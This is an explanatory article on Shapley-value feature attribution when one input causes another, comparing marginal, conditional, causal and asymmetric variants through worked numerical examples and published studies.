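# Causal and correlational feature attribution: should an explanation name the cause, the effect or both?

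## When one input causes another: the problem and three possible answers

Feature attribution explains one output of a predictive model by giving each input a number for its contribution to that output. For example, a model might predict how many bicycles a city will rent out on a given day from the season and the temperature. An attribution for a busy day in July would state how much each input contributed to the high prediction. Dividing the credit is difficult because summer brings warmer weather, which in turn leads more people to rent bicycles. The credit could go to the season as the cause, to the temperature as its effect, or to both, and established methods differ on which.

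In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) trained a model on bike-share records from Washington, D.C., for 2011 and 2012. October 10 and December 3, 2012 had almost the same temperature, 13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. An explanation that uses temperature alone is nearly the same for both days. But 13 degrees is cool for early October and mild for December, so the weather lowered predicted rentals in a good season on the first day and raised them in a poor season on the second.

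Attribution methods often disagree in other cases too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such conflicts to mathematical choices that users rarely see. When one input causes another, those choices determine which input gets the credit.

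### Models, baselines and causes

A model f is a function that turns a list of inputs, called features, into a number. Capital letters such as X1 and X2 stand for features, which vary from day to day, and small letters such as x1 and x2 stand for their values on the day in question. An attribution for a single prediction is a list of numbers, one per feature.

Those numbers are measured against a baseline, usually the model's average prediction. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead. If the bike model predicts 4,000 rentals on average and 6,000 for today, the attribution divides the difference of 2,000 rentals among the inputs.

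*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) explicitly distinguishes dividing one prediction among features from estimating a causal effect. An average causal effect describes how the outcome changes across a population when a feature changes. For example, someone who knew that each extra degree brings 100 more riders would know an effect of this kind, but would still not know how to split today's 2,000 rentals between the temperature and the season.

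A causal graph is a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here the graph is season → temperature → rentals. Correlation, unlike causation, has no direction. Ice-cream sales and bike rentals rise and fall together over the year because summer increases both, but giving away ice cream would not increase bike rentals.

Judea Pearl's do-operator puts this difference into notation. When we observe a temperature of 30 degrees, the probability that it is summer is high. Writing do(temperature = 30) means that somebody sets the temperature from outside, say with an enormous heater over the city. This doesn't change the season, so the probability of summer given do(temperature = 30) is the share of summer days in the year. In the causal direction, from season to temperature, observing and intervening give the same result. Learning that it is summer and making it summer both lead us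 to expect the same warmth, provided that nothing else causes both the season and the temperature.

Learning a feature's value and setting it to that value can lead to quite different average predictions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds half of X to half of Y, where X is an indirect cause of Y. The average prediction is 0.5. Learning that Y = 1 raises it to 0.889, because a high Y suggests a high X. Setting Y to 1 raises it only to 0.75, because a forced value of Y gives no information about X.

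### The Shapley value and what it leaves open

Most of the methods in this dispute are based on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a joint project among its participants. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first applying it to model predictions in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee with popularizing it in 2017. In this use, the participants are the model's inputs. One reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's change over all possible orders.

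Doing so requires a value function v(S), a rule that gives the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known or set. With n inputs in all, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

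With two inputs, there are only two orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bike model's expected output is 4,000 when nothing is known, 4,600 when only the season is known, 5,000 when only the temperature is known and 6,000 when both are. If the season comes first, it adds 600 and the temperature then adds 1,400. If the temperature comes first, it adds 1,000 and the season then adds another 1,000. The season's Shapley value is the average of 600 and 1,000, which is 800. The temperature's is the average of 1,400 and 1,000, which is 1,200. The two values add up to 2,000, the difference between 6,000 and 4,000 that they are meant to explain.

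Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) states as follows. Efficiency means that the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference from the baseline, where N is the set of all inputs and ∅ is the empty set. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The null player axiom gives zero to an input that never changes v, whatever else is known. Symmetry gives equal credit to two inputs that always add the same amount to v.

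This theorem guarantees less than it may seem to, since all four axioms are about v, not the model. An input can be missing from the model's formula and still not be a null player, because learning its value may change what one expects of the other inputs.

Symmetry has a similar problem. Suppose two independent inputs each take the value 1 or 2, with X1 equal to 2 with probability p and X2 equal to 2 with probability q, and the model adds them. For the input (2, 2), X1 receives an attribution of 1 − p and X2 receives 1 − q. These differ whenever p and q differ, although the model treats both inputs alike. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value farther from its own average has contributed more to the deviation from the average output. The reply seems right, but it also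 confirms that the symmetry axiom applies to the game built around the model rather than to the model itself.

It remains an open question how to build that game. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out that uniqueness holds for an abstract game, and that turning a model into one is far from trivial. Sundararajan and Najmi go further, arguing that the different constructions give such different results that they end up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That slightly overstates the problem, since the theorem does settle how to share the credit once v is chosen. But it doesn't help with choosing v, which Sarpong and Commey describe as "often the most consequential modelling choice".

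A bike model needs a temperature as well as a season, so when only the season is known, an explanation method has to fill in temperatures. There are at least three ways to do this. Suppose we know only that it is January. Marginal Shapley values use temperatures from the whole year, including July. Conditional Shapley values use temperatures from actual January days. Causal Shapley values use the temperatures that would follow if somebody had set the season to January, which in a simple chain are again January temperatures.

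Now suppose we know only that the temperature is 30 degrees. The conditional rule fills in summer dates, while the causal rule fills in dates from the whole year, because heating a city does not change the date. If the inputs were independent, all three rules would give the same results and most of the argument would disappear.

One can also choose how to weight the orders in which inputs become known. In any single order, the steps from "nothing known" to "everything known" add up to the full difference, so efficiency holds under any weighting. Frye and colleagues use this freedom to keep only orders in which known causes come before their effects, or only the reverse. Linearity and the null-player property still hold, but symmetry does not. They consider symmetry worth giving up when one input is known to cause another.

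### Three ways to divide the same prediction

A small numerical example makes the disagreement exact. Let X1 be the source variable (the season, on some numerical scale) and X2 the downstream variable (the temperature). Both average zero. On average X2 is half of X1, or E[X2 | x1] = 0.5 x1, where E is the expected value. The model is f = 2 x2, so its formula does not use the season. On the day in question, x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. The prediction is 6 and the baseline is 0, which leaves 6 units of credit to assign. Heskes and colleagues analyse this chain in general form, using letters instead of numbers.

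The temperature of 3 has two parts. The inherited part is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the temperature expected given the season. The remaining 2 is the temperature's own variation, the amount by which the day was warmer than expected. The model doubles the temperature, so the inherited part contributes 2 units to the prediction and the own variation contributes 4. Every method considered here attributes the 4 units to the temperature, but the methods differ in how they attribute the other 2.

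| Pattern | Who gets the inherited part | Credit (X1, X2) when x2 = 3 | Credit (X1, X2) for an exact copy, x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the downstream variable | (0, 6) | (0, 2) |
| Evenly split | half to each | (1, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Root cause | the source variable | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |

Heskes and colleagues worked out which methods produce which row. In this chain, marginal values give the direct pattern, conditional and causal values averaged over all orders give the evenly split pattern, and values averaged only over orders that put the cause first give the root-cause pattern.

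The last column of the table describes a chain without noise, where X2 is always exactly half of X1. So x1 = 2 forces x2 = 1, and the prediction is 2. The temperature has no variation of its own, so the whole prediction is inherited from the season. This is the only case in which the root-cause pattern always credits the season alone. In the noisy chain, x2 can also equal 1 by chance, and the numbers for that day are then the same. In the ordinary case, the label "root cause" overstates what the pattern does, because with x2 = 3 the temperature still receives twice as much credit as the season.

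Own variation can also be negative, as it was on that cool October day. If x1 = 2 but x2 is only 0.5, the prediction is 1. The root-cause pattern gives (2, −1) because the season added 2 units and the chilly weather took 1 away. The evenly split pattern gives (1, 0), so x2, the only variable in the model's formula, gets no credit. The direct pattern gives (0, 1), which doesn't show that the day was cold for the season.

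Many papers in this literature use examples in which one input is an exact copy of another, because they simplify the question, but people draw opposite lessons from them. Frye and colleagues suggest that when one input fully determines another, one might want all the credit to go to the determining input. Janzing and colleagues use two identical inputs, only one of which appears in the formula, and treat any credit to the unused one as an error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) still uses a two-variable example to explain that causal Shapley values leave some credit with the downstream variable because they include the situation in which nobody has yet set the source.

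### Causes in the program and causes in the world

Both camps appeal to causation, but in different systems. One camp means causation in the program, where inputs cause the output in the sense that changing an input can change the result. The other means causation in the world, where season causes temperature whether or not a program models it.

Janzing and colleagues formally separate an object's true features from the values a user enters into the algorithm, using different symbols for each. January temperatures rarely reach 30 degrees, but a user can type "January" in one field and "30" in the next, and changing one field leaves the other as it was. So no input causes another inside the program. Setting some inputs with the do-operator leaves the rest at their usual joint distribution, and the causal calculation reduces to the marginal one. This argument is attractive because it doesn't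 require knowing how seasons and temperatures are related, only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

Heskes and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject the separation. They want the explanation to reflect how features affect one another in the world. They object that marginal values ignore root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers. Frye and colleagues likewise distinguish causal structure in the data from the causal process by which a model turns features into a prediction.

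In the numerical chain, the disagreement is over the average prediction under do(X1 = 2). In the program, setting the season field to 2 leaves the temperature field at its usual average of 0, so the average prediction is 0. In the world, setting the season to 2 raises the average temperature to 1, so the average prediction is 2. An answer of 0 leads to the direct pattern, while an answer of 2 leads to one of the other two, depending on the orders. Both camps use Pearl's operator correctly, but they apply it to different graphs. A developer who wants to know whether the code uses the season needs the program's answer, while somebody who wonders why summer days get high predictions needs the answer for the world.

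### Two meanings of "interventional"

The literature uses the word "interventional" for both answers. After the argument of Janzing and colleagues, "interventional" Shapley values came to mean marginal ones, and Heskes and colleagues called theirs "causal" because "interventional" was already taken. Chen and colleagues write their interventional value function with do(S) and explain that it breaks the dependence between the known features and the rest. The documentation of SHAP, the most widely used software library for Shapley values, offers an "interventional" option that treats dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". This option ignores the effect of season on temperature, though a newcomer could reasonably read the description as meaning that it takes that effect into account. The documentation cites the paper by Janzing and colleagues for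 those rules.

Other authors use "interventional" in the opposite sense. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, February 2025) defines interventional values as those that break the dependencies between features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, February 2025) defines an interventional baseline as one that follows the causal structure of the data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses. It builds an "interventional value function" on a causal graph of the world, but its survey of related work mentions "interventional variants" of a tree algorithm, where the word has the marginal sense.

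The term "causal" is safer, but papers still use it inconsistently. Witter and colleagues treat "do-Shapley values" and "causal Shapley values" as synonyms, whereas *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses "causal Shapley values" for those that explain the model's output and "do-Shapley values" for those that explain the real outcome the model tries to predict.

Notation does not help much either. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives the marginal formula and then writes the same quantity with a do-operator. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the marginal formula matches an intervention in a causal graph with no dependencies between features, so the two readings coincide there. Heskes and colleagues prove that they also coincide when every dependency comes from a hidden common cause. They differ when one input causes another. The quickest test of a method that is described as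 interventional is therefore to check what it returns for the chain above when only X1 = 2 is known. The method is marginal if it returns 0 and causal if it returns 2.

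## Crediting what the model reads, or what correlates with it

Marginal and conditional Shapley values don't require knowing what causes what. Marginal values credit an input for how the model uses it, while conditional values credit it for the information it provides about the prediction, including through its correlations with other inputs.

The dispute between them began with how SHAP was first implemented. When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined its value function with conditional expectations, but their algorithm, Kernel SHAP, filled in unknown inputs as though all inputs were independent, so in practice it computed marginal values. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treated this shortcut as a source of error and developed better estimates of the conditional distribution. Later that year, Janzing and colleagues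 argued that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations, and that it was a mistake to try to "improve" it by estimating conditional ones.

### The argument for ignoring correlations

Janzing and colleagues start from the premise that an attribution describes an algorithm, and that an algorithm's inputs cause its output. This holds even when, in the real world, the predicted quantity causes the inputs. In a program that predicts a disease from its symptoms, for example, the symptoms cause the output, although the disease causes the symptoms.

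Their second premise is that an input field is distinct from the real feature it records, and their third is that setting one field leaves the others as they were. Unknown inputs should then come from the distribution they had before anyone touched the known ones:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here Y is the program's output, X_S are the inputs in the known set S, and X_rest are all the others. The average on the right is over the usual joint distribution of X_rest, so the unknown inputs keep their correlations with one another and lose only their connection to the known ones. Conditional expectations fail by this standard because they mix the influence of one input with that of others.

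In the numerical chain, X2 is on average half of X1, the model is f = 2 x2, and the day's values are x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. Under the marginal rule, the average prediction is 0 when neither value is known. It is still 0 when only x1 is known, because the model does not read X1 and the unknown X2 keeps its average of 0. Once x2 is known, the prediction is 6, whether or not x1 is known. So X1 adds 0 and X2 adds 6, whichever is revealed first, which is the direct pattern, (0, 6).

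For linear models, Chen and colleagues give a formula that makes it unnecessary to go through the orders. The marginal Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = β(i) × (x(i) − μ(i))

where β(i) is the input's coefficient in the model and μ(i) is its average value. In the chain, this is 0 × 2 for the season and 2 × 3 for the temperature. The formula contains no correlations, so the result would be the same if the season and the temperature had nothing to do with each other.

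### Credit for an input the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues' main example has two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so it ignores x2. The two rules differ only when x2 is the one known input:

| Known inputs | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | x1 | x1 |
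| x2 only | x1 | 1/2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Under the conditional rule, learning x2 first changes the expected output from 1/2 to x1, because x1 can be inferred from x2. Learning x2 after x1 changes nothing. The credit for x2 is the average of these two changes, x1 − 1/2 and 0, which is x1/2 − 1/4. When both inputs equal 1, x2 gets a credit of 1/4, the same as x1, even though the model uses only x1. Under the marginal rule, x2 changes nothing in either order and gets zero credit.

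The example depends on what Sundararajan and Najmi call the dummy axiom. An input is a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other inputs have, and the axiom requires every dummy to get zero credit. This axiom applies to the model f, while Shapley's null player axiom applies to v, so conditional values can satisfy the null player axiom and still violate the dummy axiom.

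Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression, which they fitted to records of 442 patients with ten features each. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional values also gave credit to the other seven features. They worry that a fairness auditor might require that a model not use a certain feature, find that the feature has a large attribution, and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

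Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, use fairness to argue the opposite. If the other inputs together reveal a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex input with a formula that computes sex from those inputs. The new model makes the same predictions about real people and is just as biased, but it no longer uses the sex input, so that input's marginal value is zero.

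They tried a version of this on US census data. They took a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal value of sex nevertheless fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a zero marginal value as proof that a model is fair. But a non-zero conditional value does not prove that a model is unfair either. In Janzing and colleagues' example, x2 gets credit although the model is not designed to reconstruct it. Similarly, a model that used only weekly working hours would give sex some credit wherever men and women work different hours, whether or not working hours are a legitimate basis for the prediction. The conditional value shows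 that sex and the prediction are related, but an auditor still has to find out why.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the dummy axiom so that an input must get zero credit only if it affects neither the model's output nor the probability of the data. The unused copy no longer counts as a dummy, because changing it alone would produce a combination that never occurs. But the credits now add up to a difference in the product of the prediction and the input's probability density, which is harder to interpret than a difference in the prediction alone.

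### Impossible inputs

Aas and colleagues instead want v(S) to be close to the model's actual prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The conditional expectation is the best estimate because it has the smallest average squared error. For example, if we know only that it is January, averaging over July temperatures would give a poor estimate of the day's predicted rentals. Since features in real data are rarely independent, they warn that explanations that assume independence "might be very wrong".

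Marginal sampling also feeds the model combinations of inputs that cannot exist. Frye and colleagues' paper on asymmetric values gives an example from the census data, which record both marital status and a person's relationship to others in the household. If the known input is "never married", a marginal draw can add "husband". Researchers call such combinations "off-manifold", where the manifold is the set of combinations that can occur in real data.

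A model has never seen impossible cases in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet that output still enters the average. Frye and colleagues add that many formulas can agree on every real case and disagree on the impossible ones. They point out that conditional values are the same for all these formulas, while marginal values differ.

They also ran a test in which they knew the correct explanation. Each of 10,000 artificial data points had 20 features. In ordinary points, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. A correct explanation would give the five largest credits to those five features. Marginal values put at least one other feature in the top five for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and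 for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values made this error far less often.

The marginal rule fails because marginal sampling combines features from points near 0 with features from points near 1, which creates new outliers. The test is especially hard for this rule because the detector flags broken correlations, which marginal sampling produces. The objection has no force in the numerical chain, however, because the model there is 2 x2 everywhere and so cannot behave strangely where there are no data. The harm from impossible inputs depends on how the model extrapolates, which is hard to know in advance for a large neural network or a set of decision trees.

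*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who is 35. The data also contain a column called "life stage", which age fully determines. Kernel SHAP ranks life stage as the most important input, with a credit of 0.23. It calculates this credit by evaluating the model on people who are 35 and whose life stage is "older".

Their remedy is to keep marginal sampling but exclude combinations that break a rule of the database. Life stage then gets an attribution of zero, and age becomes the most important input. Where such rules exist, this is an attractive compromise because it avoids estimating a whole conditional distribution. It does less for ordinary correlations. For example, it would not exclude a mild day in December, which is unusual but breaks no rule.

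### An even split, whichever way the arrow points

In the chain, the conditional rule differs from the marginal one only when x1 = 2 is known and x2 is not. The expected temperature is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the expected prediction is 2 instead of 0. Both rules give 0 when nothing is known and 6 whenever x2 is known.

If the season comes first, it adds 2 and the temperature then adds 4. If the temperature comes first, it adds 6 and the season adds nothing. The averages are 1 for the season and 5 for the temperature, so the 2 units that the season contributes through the temperature are split evenly between them.

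Apart from the model and the day's values, this calculation used only the fact that E[X2 | x1] = 0.5 x1. That fact describes how the two variables vary together but doesn't determine which one causes the other. If X2 caused X1 instead, and their joint distribution stayed the same, every value of v would be unchanged, and so would the attribution of (1, 5).

If the arrow is reversed, X1 could be ice-cream sales, which depend on the temperature. The conditional rule would then credit ice cream with 1 of the 6 units in a prediction about bicycles, although selling more ice cream would affect neither the temperature nor the model. So the season's credit in the original chain does not depend on its being a cause, since any variable with the same correlation would get as much. The marginal rule also gives the same result, (0, 6), for both directions of the arrow.

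Chen and colleagues show the same levelling with a model whose three inputs have coefficients 1, 2 and 3. Each input averages 0 and equals 1 in the case being explained. If the inputs are independent, their credits are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third are correlated, their conditional values move towards each other, and at perfect correlation each would be 2.5, even though the model's coefficients have not changed.

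### Two cases from US health surveys

Chen and colleagues also compared the rules on data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a long-running series of US health surveys. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, then computed attributions for BMI and the four features the model used.

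Marginal values gave BMI no credit. Conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model, and the other features received less than when Chen and colleagues explained the predictions with only the four features that the model used. The model has no field for BMI, so BMI cannot have influenced the calculation. But someone who knew only a person's BMI could guess the prediction better, and the credit measures this. Chen and colleagues see a use for conditional values in checking whether a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded, though they note that a simple analysis of correlations can also do this.

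Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, report a stranger result from an earlier round of the survey, with 9,932 people and 18 measurements. Their model of 100 decision trees predicted survival, with a higher output meaning a higher risk of death. They explained the prediction for a 40-year-old by comparison with a 35-year-old. Marginal values gave age a credit of 0.1, so being older raised the predicted risk. Conditional values gave it −0.26, as if being older protected against death, even though age and early death are positively correlated in the data.

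Wang and colleagues trace the change of sign to the orders in which another measurement becomes known before age. Their example is blood magnesium, which was 1.19 for the 40-year-old and 1.37 for the 35-year-old.

1. The magnesium level becomes known first. In the data, people with this level are on average older than 40, so the expected age rises above 40.
2. A higher expected age means a higher expected risk. The rule credits this increase to magnesium, which gets 0.2 in total, compared with 0.02 under the marginal rule.
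3. The age then becomes known. It is 40, lower than the magnesium level had suggested, so the expected risk falls.
4. The rule assigns this fall to age, as a negative contribution.

This does not happen when age comes before magnesium. But conditional Shapley values average over all orders, and for this person the negative steps outweighed the positive ones. Magnesium may not account for all of the −0.26, since any measurement correlated with age can have the same effect. Serum protein also changed sign, from −0.09 to 0.07. Wang and colleagues used a single person for comparison here, but say the pattern also held in an example with 100.

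The chain can also produce a change of sign. Suppose x1 is still 2 but x2 is only 0.2, so the prediction is 0.4. The marginal rule gives the temperature 0.4, because it is slightly above its yearly average. The conditional rule gives it −0.6, the average of 0.4 (if the temperature comes first) and −1.6 (if the season does). A negative number is a sensible way to express that the day was cool for summer.

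"Young for her magnesium level" is a much odder description, because seasons produce temperatures but magnesium levels do not make people older. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and both numbers correctly describe how new information changes expectations. We need to know the causal direction to see that the first comparison is natural and the second is not, and the conditional rule ignores causal direction. A patient who read −0.26 as a statement about ageing would be badly misled.

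### A "catch-22", and some replies

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between the two rules "a catch-22". The marginal rule needs the model's output for inputs unlike anything in its training data. In their example, a model has inputs X1, X2 and X3, where X3 is the product of the first two, so once x1 and x2 are known, almost any random draw for X3 is impossible. They also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

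The product example also raises a difficulty for Janzing and colleagues' third premise. If the software itself calculates X3 from the other two inputs, setting X1 changes X3, so whether the inputs are separate depends on whether "the program" includes that calculation.

Kumar and colleagues make two objections to the conditional rule. First, an exact calculation with d features requires 2^d different distributions, so explaining the original model requires building a second model of the data. Second, the results depend on which features are included in the explanation, even when the extra ones contain no new information.

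We can check their second point in the chain. Suppose we add an exact copy of the season column to the data. The temperature now comes first in only a third of the orders, so its credit falls from 5 to about 4.67. The two season columns get 0.67 each, or 1.33 together instead of 1. With more copies, their combined share approaches 2. If we copy the temperature column instead, the season's share falls from 1 to 0.67, and approaches 0 as we add more copies. So the inherited part divides evenly only because each variable has one column. Marginal values do not change when we add a copy that the model doesn't read.

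Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is not a flaw in the Shapley value, because each is meaningful in its proper context. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data", and their experiments on loans and genes favour a different rule in each case. This answers the complaint that neither rule is right in general, but the technical problems remain. Someone who has chosen the right rule for their purpose may still object that marginal values depend on the model's behaviour on never-married husbands, or that conditional values change when a column is duplicated.

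Recent work mostly accepts that the two rules answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for finding faults in a model and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, prefers conditional values for his purpose but writes that the choice "is not a settled matter". Current usage is also divided, since *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional formulation as standard, while Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use the marginal one by default.

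Gnasso's simulation shows how much conditional and marginal importance can differ. It measures a feature's importance as the amount of variation in the predictions, over a whole data set, that the feature accounts for. The model is f = 2 x1 + x3, which does not use X2, a feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. The conditional importance is 2.72 for X1 and 1.28 for X2, while the marginal importance is 4 for X1 and 0 for X2. In 60 simulated data sets of 500 cases each, X2 was significant every time under the conditional method and 5% of the time under the marginal method, the rate expected by chance.

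The same simulation confirms that conditional values are hard to estimate when features are closely related, which is when the choice of rule matters most. Gnasso's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% and 70% of the time for the two correlated features. At correlations of about 0.9 or more, he recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of related features. In a causal chain, that would mean crediting the season and the temperature jointly.

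Simpler estimates of the conditional expectation can fail completely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider averaging over past cases with exactly the same feature values. If measurements are precise, the only such case may be the one being explained. The first feature in each order then identifies the case and takes all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

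Sometimes only an explanation that is true to the data is possible. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) deals with cases in which an outsider has the data and the predictions but cannot run the model, and so cannot test it on new combinations of inputs. Readers may also have preferences. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts gave the best clarity ratings to a variant that draws every unknown input separately, ignoring even the correlations among the unknown inputs. This variant produces more impossible combinations than the ordinary marginal rule, so a clearer explanation can be less realistic.

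Other researchers have asked how much marginal values can reveal about causes in the world. The causal reading of these values relies on a graph with no arrows between features, and *FADO* (2026) points out that this is generally not the graph that produced the data. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) study a simpler quantity than the Shapley value, the average change in a model's output when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales can show such a change even though ice cream doesn't cause drowning.

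Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this change is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the real outcome. The data must include all the relevant variables and no consequences of the outcome, the model must have learned the true probabilities, and the correlations in the data must faithfully reflect the causal graph. These conditions are demanding, and even when they hold, the result identifies only direct causes. If the season affects bike rentals only through the temperature, changing the season input in a perfect model has no effect, just as the marginal rule gives the season no credit.

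## Putting the root cause first, or the nearest cause

Marginal and conditional Shapley values fill in unknown inputs differently, but both give every order of the inputs the same weight. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019, keep the conditional rule but let the weights differ. Someone who knows that one input causes another can then favor orders that put the cause first, or orders that put the effect first.

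### The argument against symmetry

Under the conditional rule, symmetry requires equal credit for two inputs if, whatever else we know, they carry the same information about the prediction. According to Frye and colleagues, this usually happens when each input's value determines the other's. For example, if the temperature were always exactly half of the season's value, knowing either one would be as good as knowing both. Symmetry would then split the credit evenly, even if we wanted to give it all to the season because seasons cause temperatures.

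A reviewer of Frye and colleagues found this argument "a bit circular". It does assume that a cause deserves more credit than an equally informative effect, and anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to give up symmetry. But it also shows that symmetry prevents an explanation from favoring the cause. Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* similarly describes symmetry as the condition that keeps outside knowledge from influencing an explanation. Knowing what causes what is outside knowledge, since the conditional rule ignores it.

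### Weighting the orders

Frye and colleagues let the user choose a weight w(π) for each order π in which the inputs can become known. The asymmetric Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ w(π) × [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ]

where the sum runs over all orders, and B is the set of inputs that come before i in the order π. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If all n! orders get the same weight, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

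Averages of this kind may violate symmetry, but they satisfy the other three axioms. Frye and colleagues cite theorems from game theory for the converse, that only such averages satisfy all three. Strictly, the converse also needs a condition that excludes negative weights, since weights of 2 and −1 on two orders would satisfy the axioms too. Game theorists had studied these averages for decades as "random-order values" and "quasivalues".

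Without symmetry, the axioms no longer single out one attribution. Revealing the inputs in alphabetical order satisfies the other three just as well as revealing causes first. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Frye and colleagues call their method mathematically principled because it preserves these three axioms. That shows only that the axioms permit causal orders, so the case for using causal orders has to rest on what the resulting numbers mean.

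### Causes first and effects first

The distal (remote) weighting uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and weights those orders equally. The proximate (immediate) weighting uses only orders in which effects come before their known causes. Neither requires a complete causal graph. If we know only that age influences education, the distal weighting puts age before education and lets the other inputs appear anywhere. If we know nothing about causes, both weightings give ordinary Shapley values.

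In the numerical chain, where f = 2 x2, x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the conditional rule gives an expected prediction of 0 when we know nothing, 2 when we know only x1, and 6 whenever we know x2. Each weighting leaves a single order:

| Weighting | Order | Credit for X1 | Credit for X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal | X1, then X2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Proximate | X2, then X1 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

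The distal 2 is the amount by which the season alone raises the expected prediction, with the temperature varying as it usually does in that season. The 4 is what the actual temperature adds once the season is known, so it measures how unusually warm the day was for that season. The proximate 6 is the amount by which the temperature alone raises the expected prediction, including the part that comes from the season. The 0 is what the season adds once the temperature is known. The two orders can also be mixed. If the season-first order has weight w, the credit for season and temperature is (2w, 6 − 2w), so weighting the orders equally gives (1, 5).

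In this chain, the proximate weighting gives the same answer as marginal Shapley values, but only because of the particular model. Suppose the model were x1 + 2 x2, which predicts 8 for this day, and the best guess of the season from the temperature were 0.5 x2. Marginal Shapley values would give 2 to the season and 6 to the temperature, matching the terms of the formula. Under the proximate weighting, learning the temperature first would raise the expected prediction to 7.5, because a temperature of 3 contributes 6 directly and suggests a season of 1.5. The temperature would then get 7.5 and the season 0.5. The proximate weighting can therefore give an effect credit for the information it carries about its cause.

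The distal weighting avoids this backward inference if the causal order is complete and no hidden factor influences several inputs. If X1 were ice-cream sales, which depend on the temperature, the temperature would come first and receive all 6 units. In the health survey, putting age before blood magnesium would prevent the comparison in which a 40-year-old counted as young for her magnesium level.

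Under the marginal rule, reordering changes nothing in the chain. Any method that uses the order to shift inherited credit must account for the correlation between the two inputs.

### What happened when causes came first

Frye and colleagues tried the distal weighting on US census records. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The network was right for 85% of people, compared with 76% for always giving the more common answer. The distal weighting put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, which included education, marital status and occupation. It allowed any order within each group.

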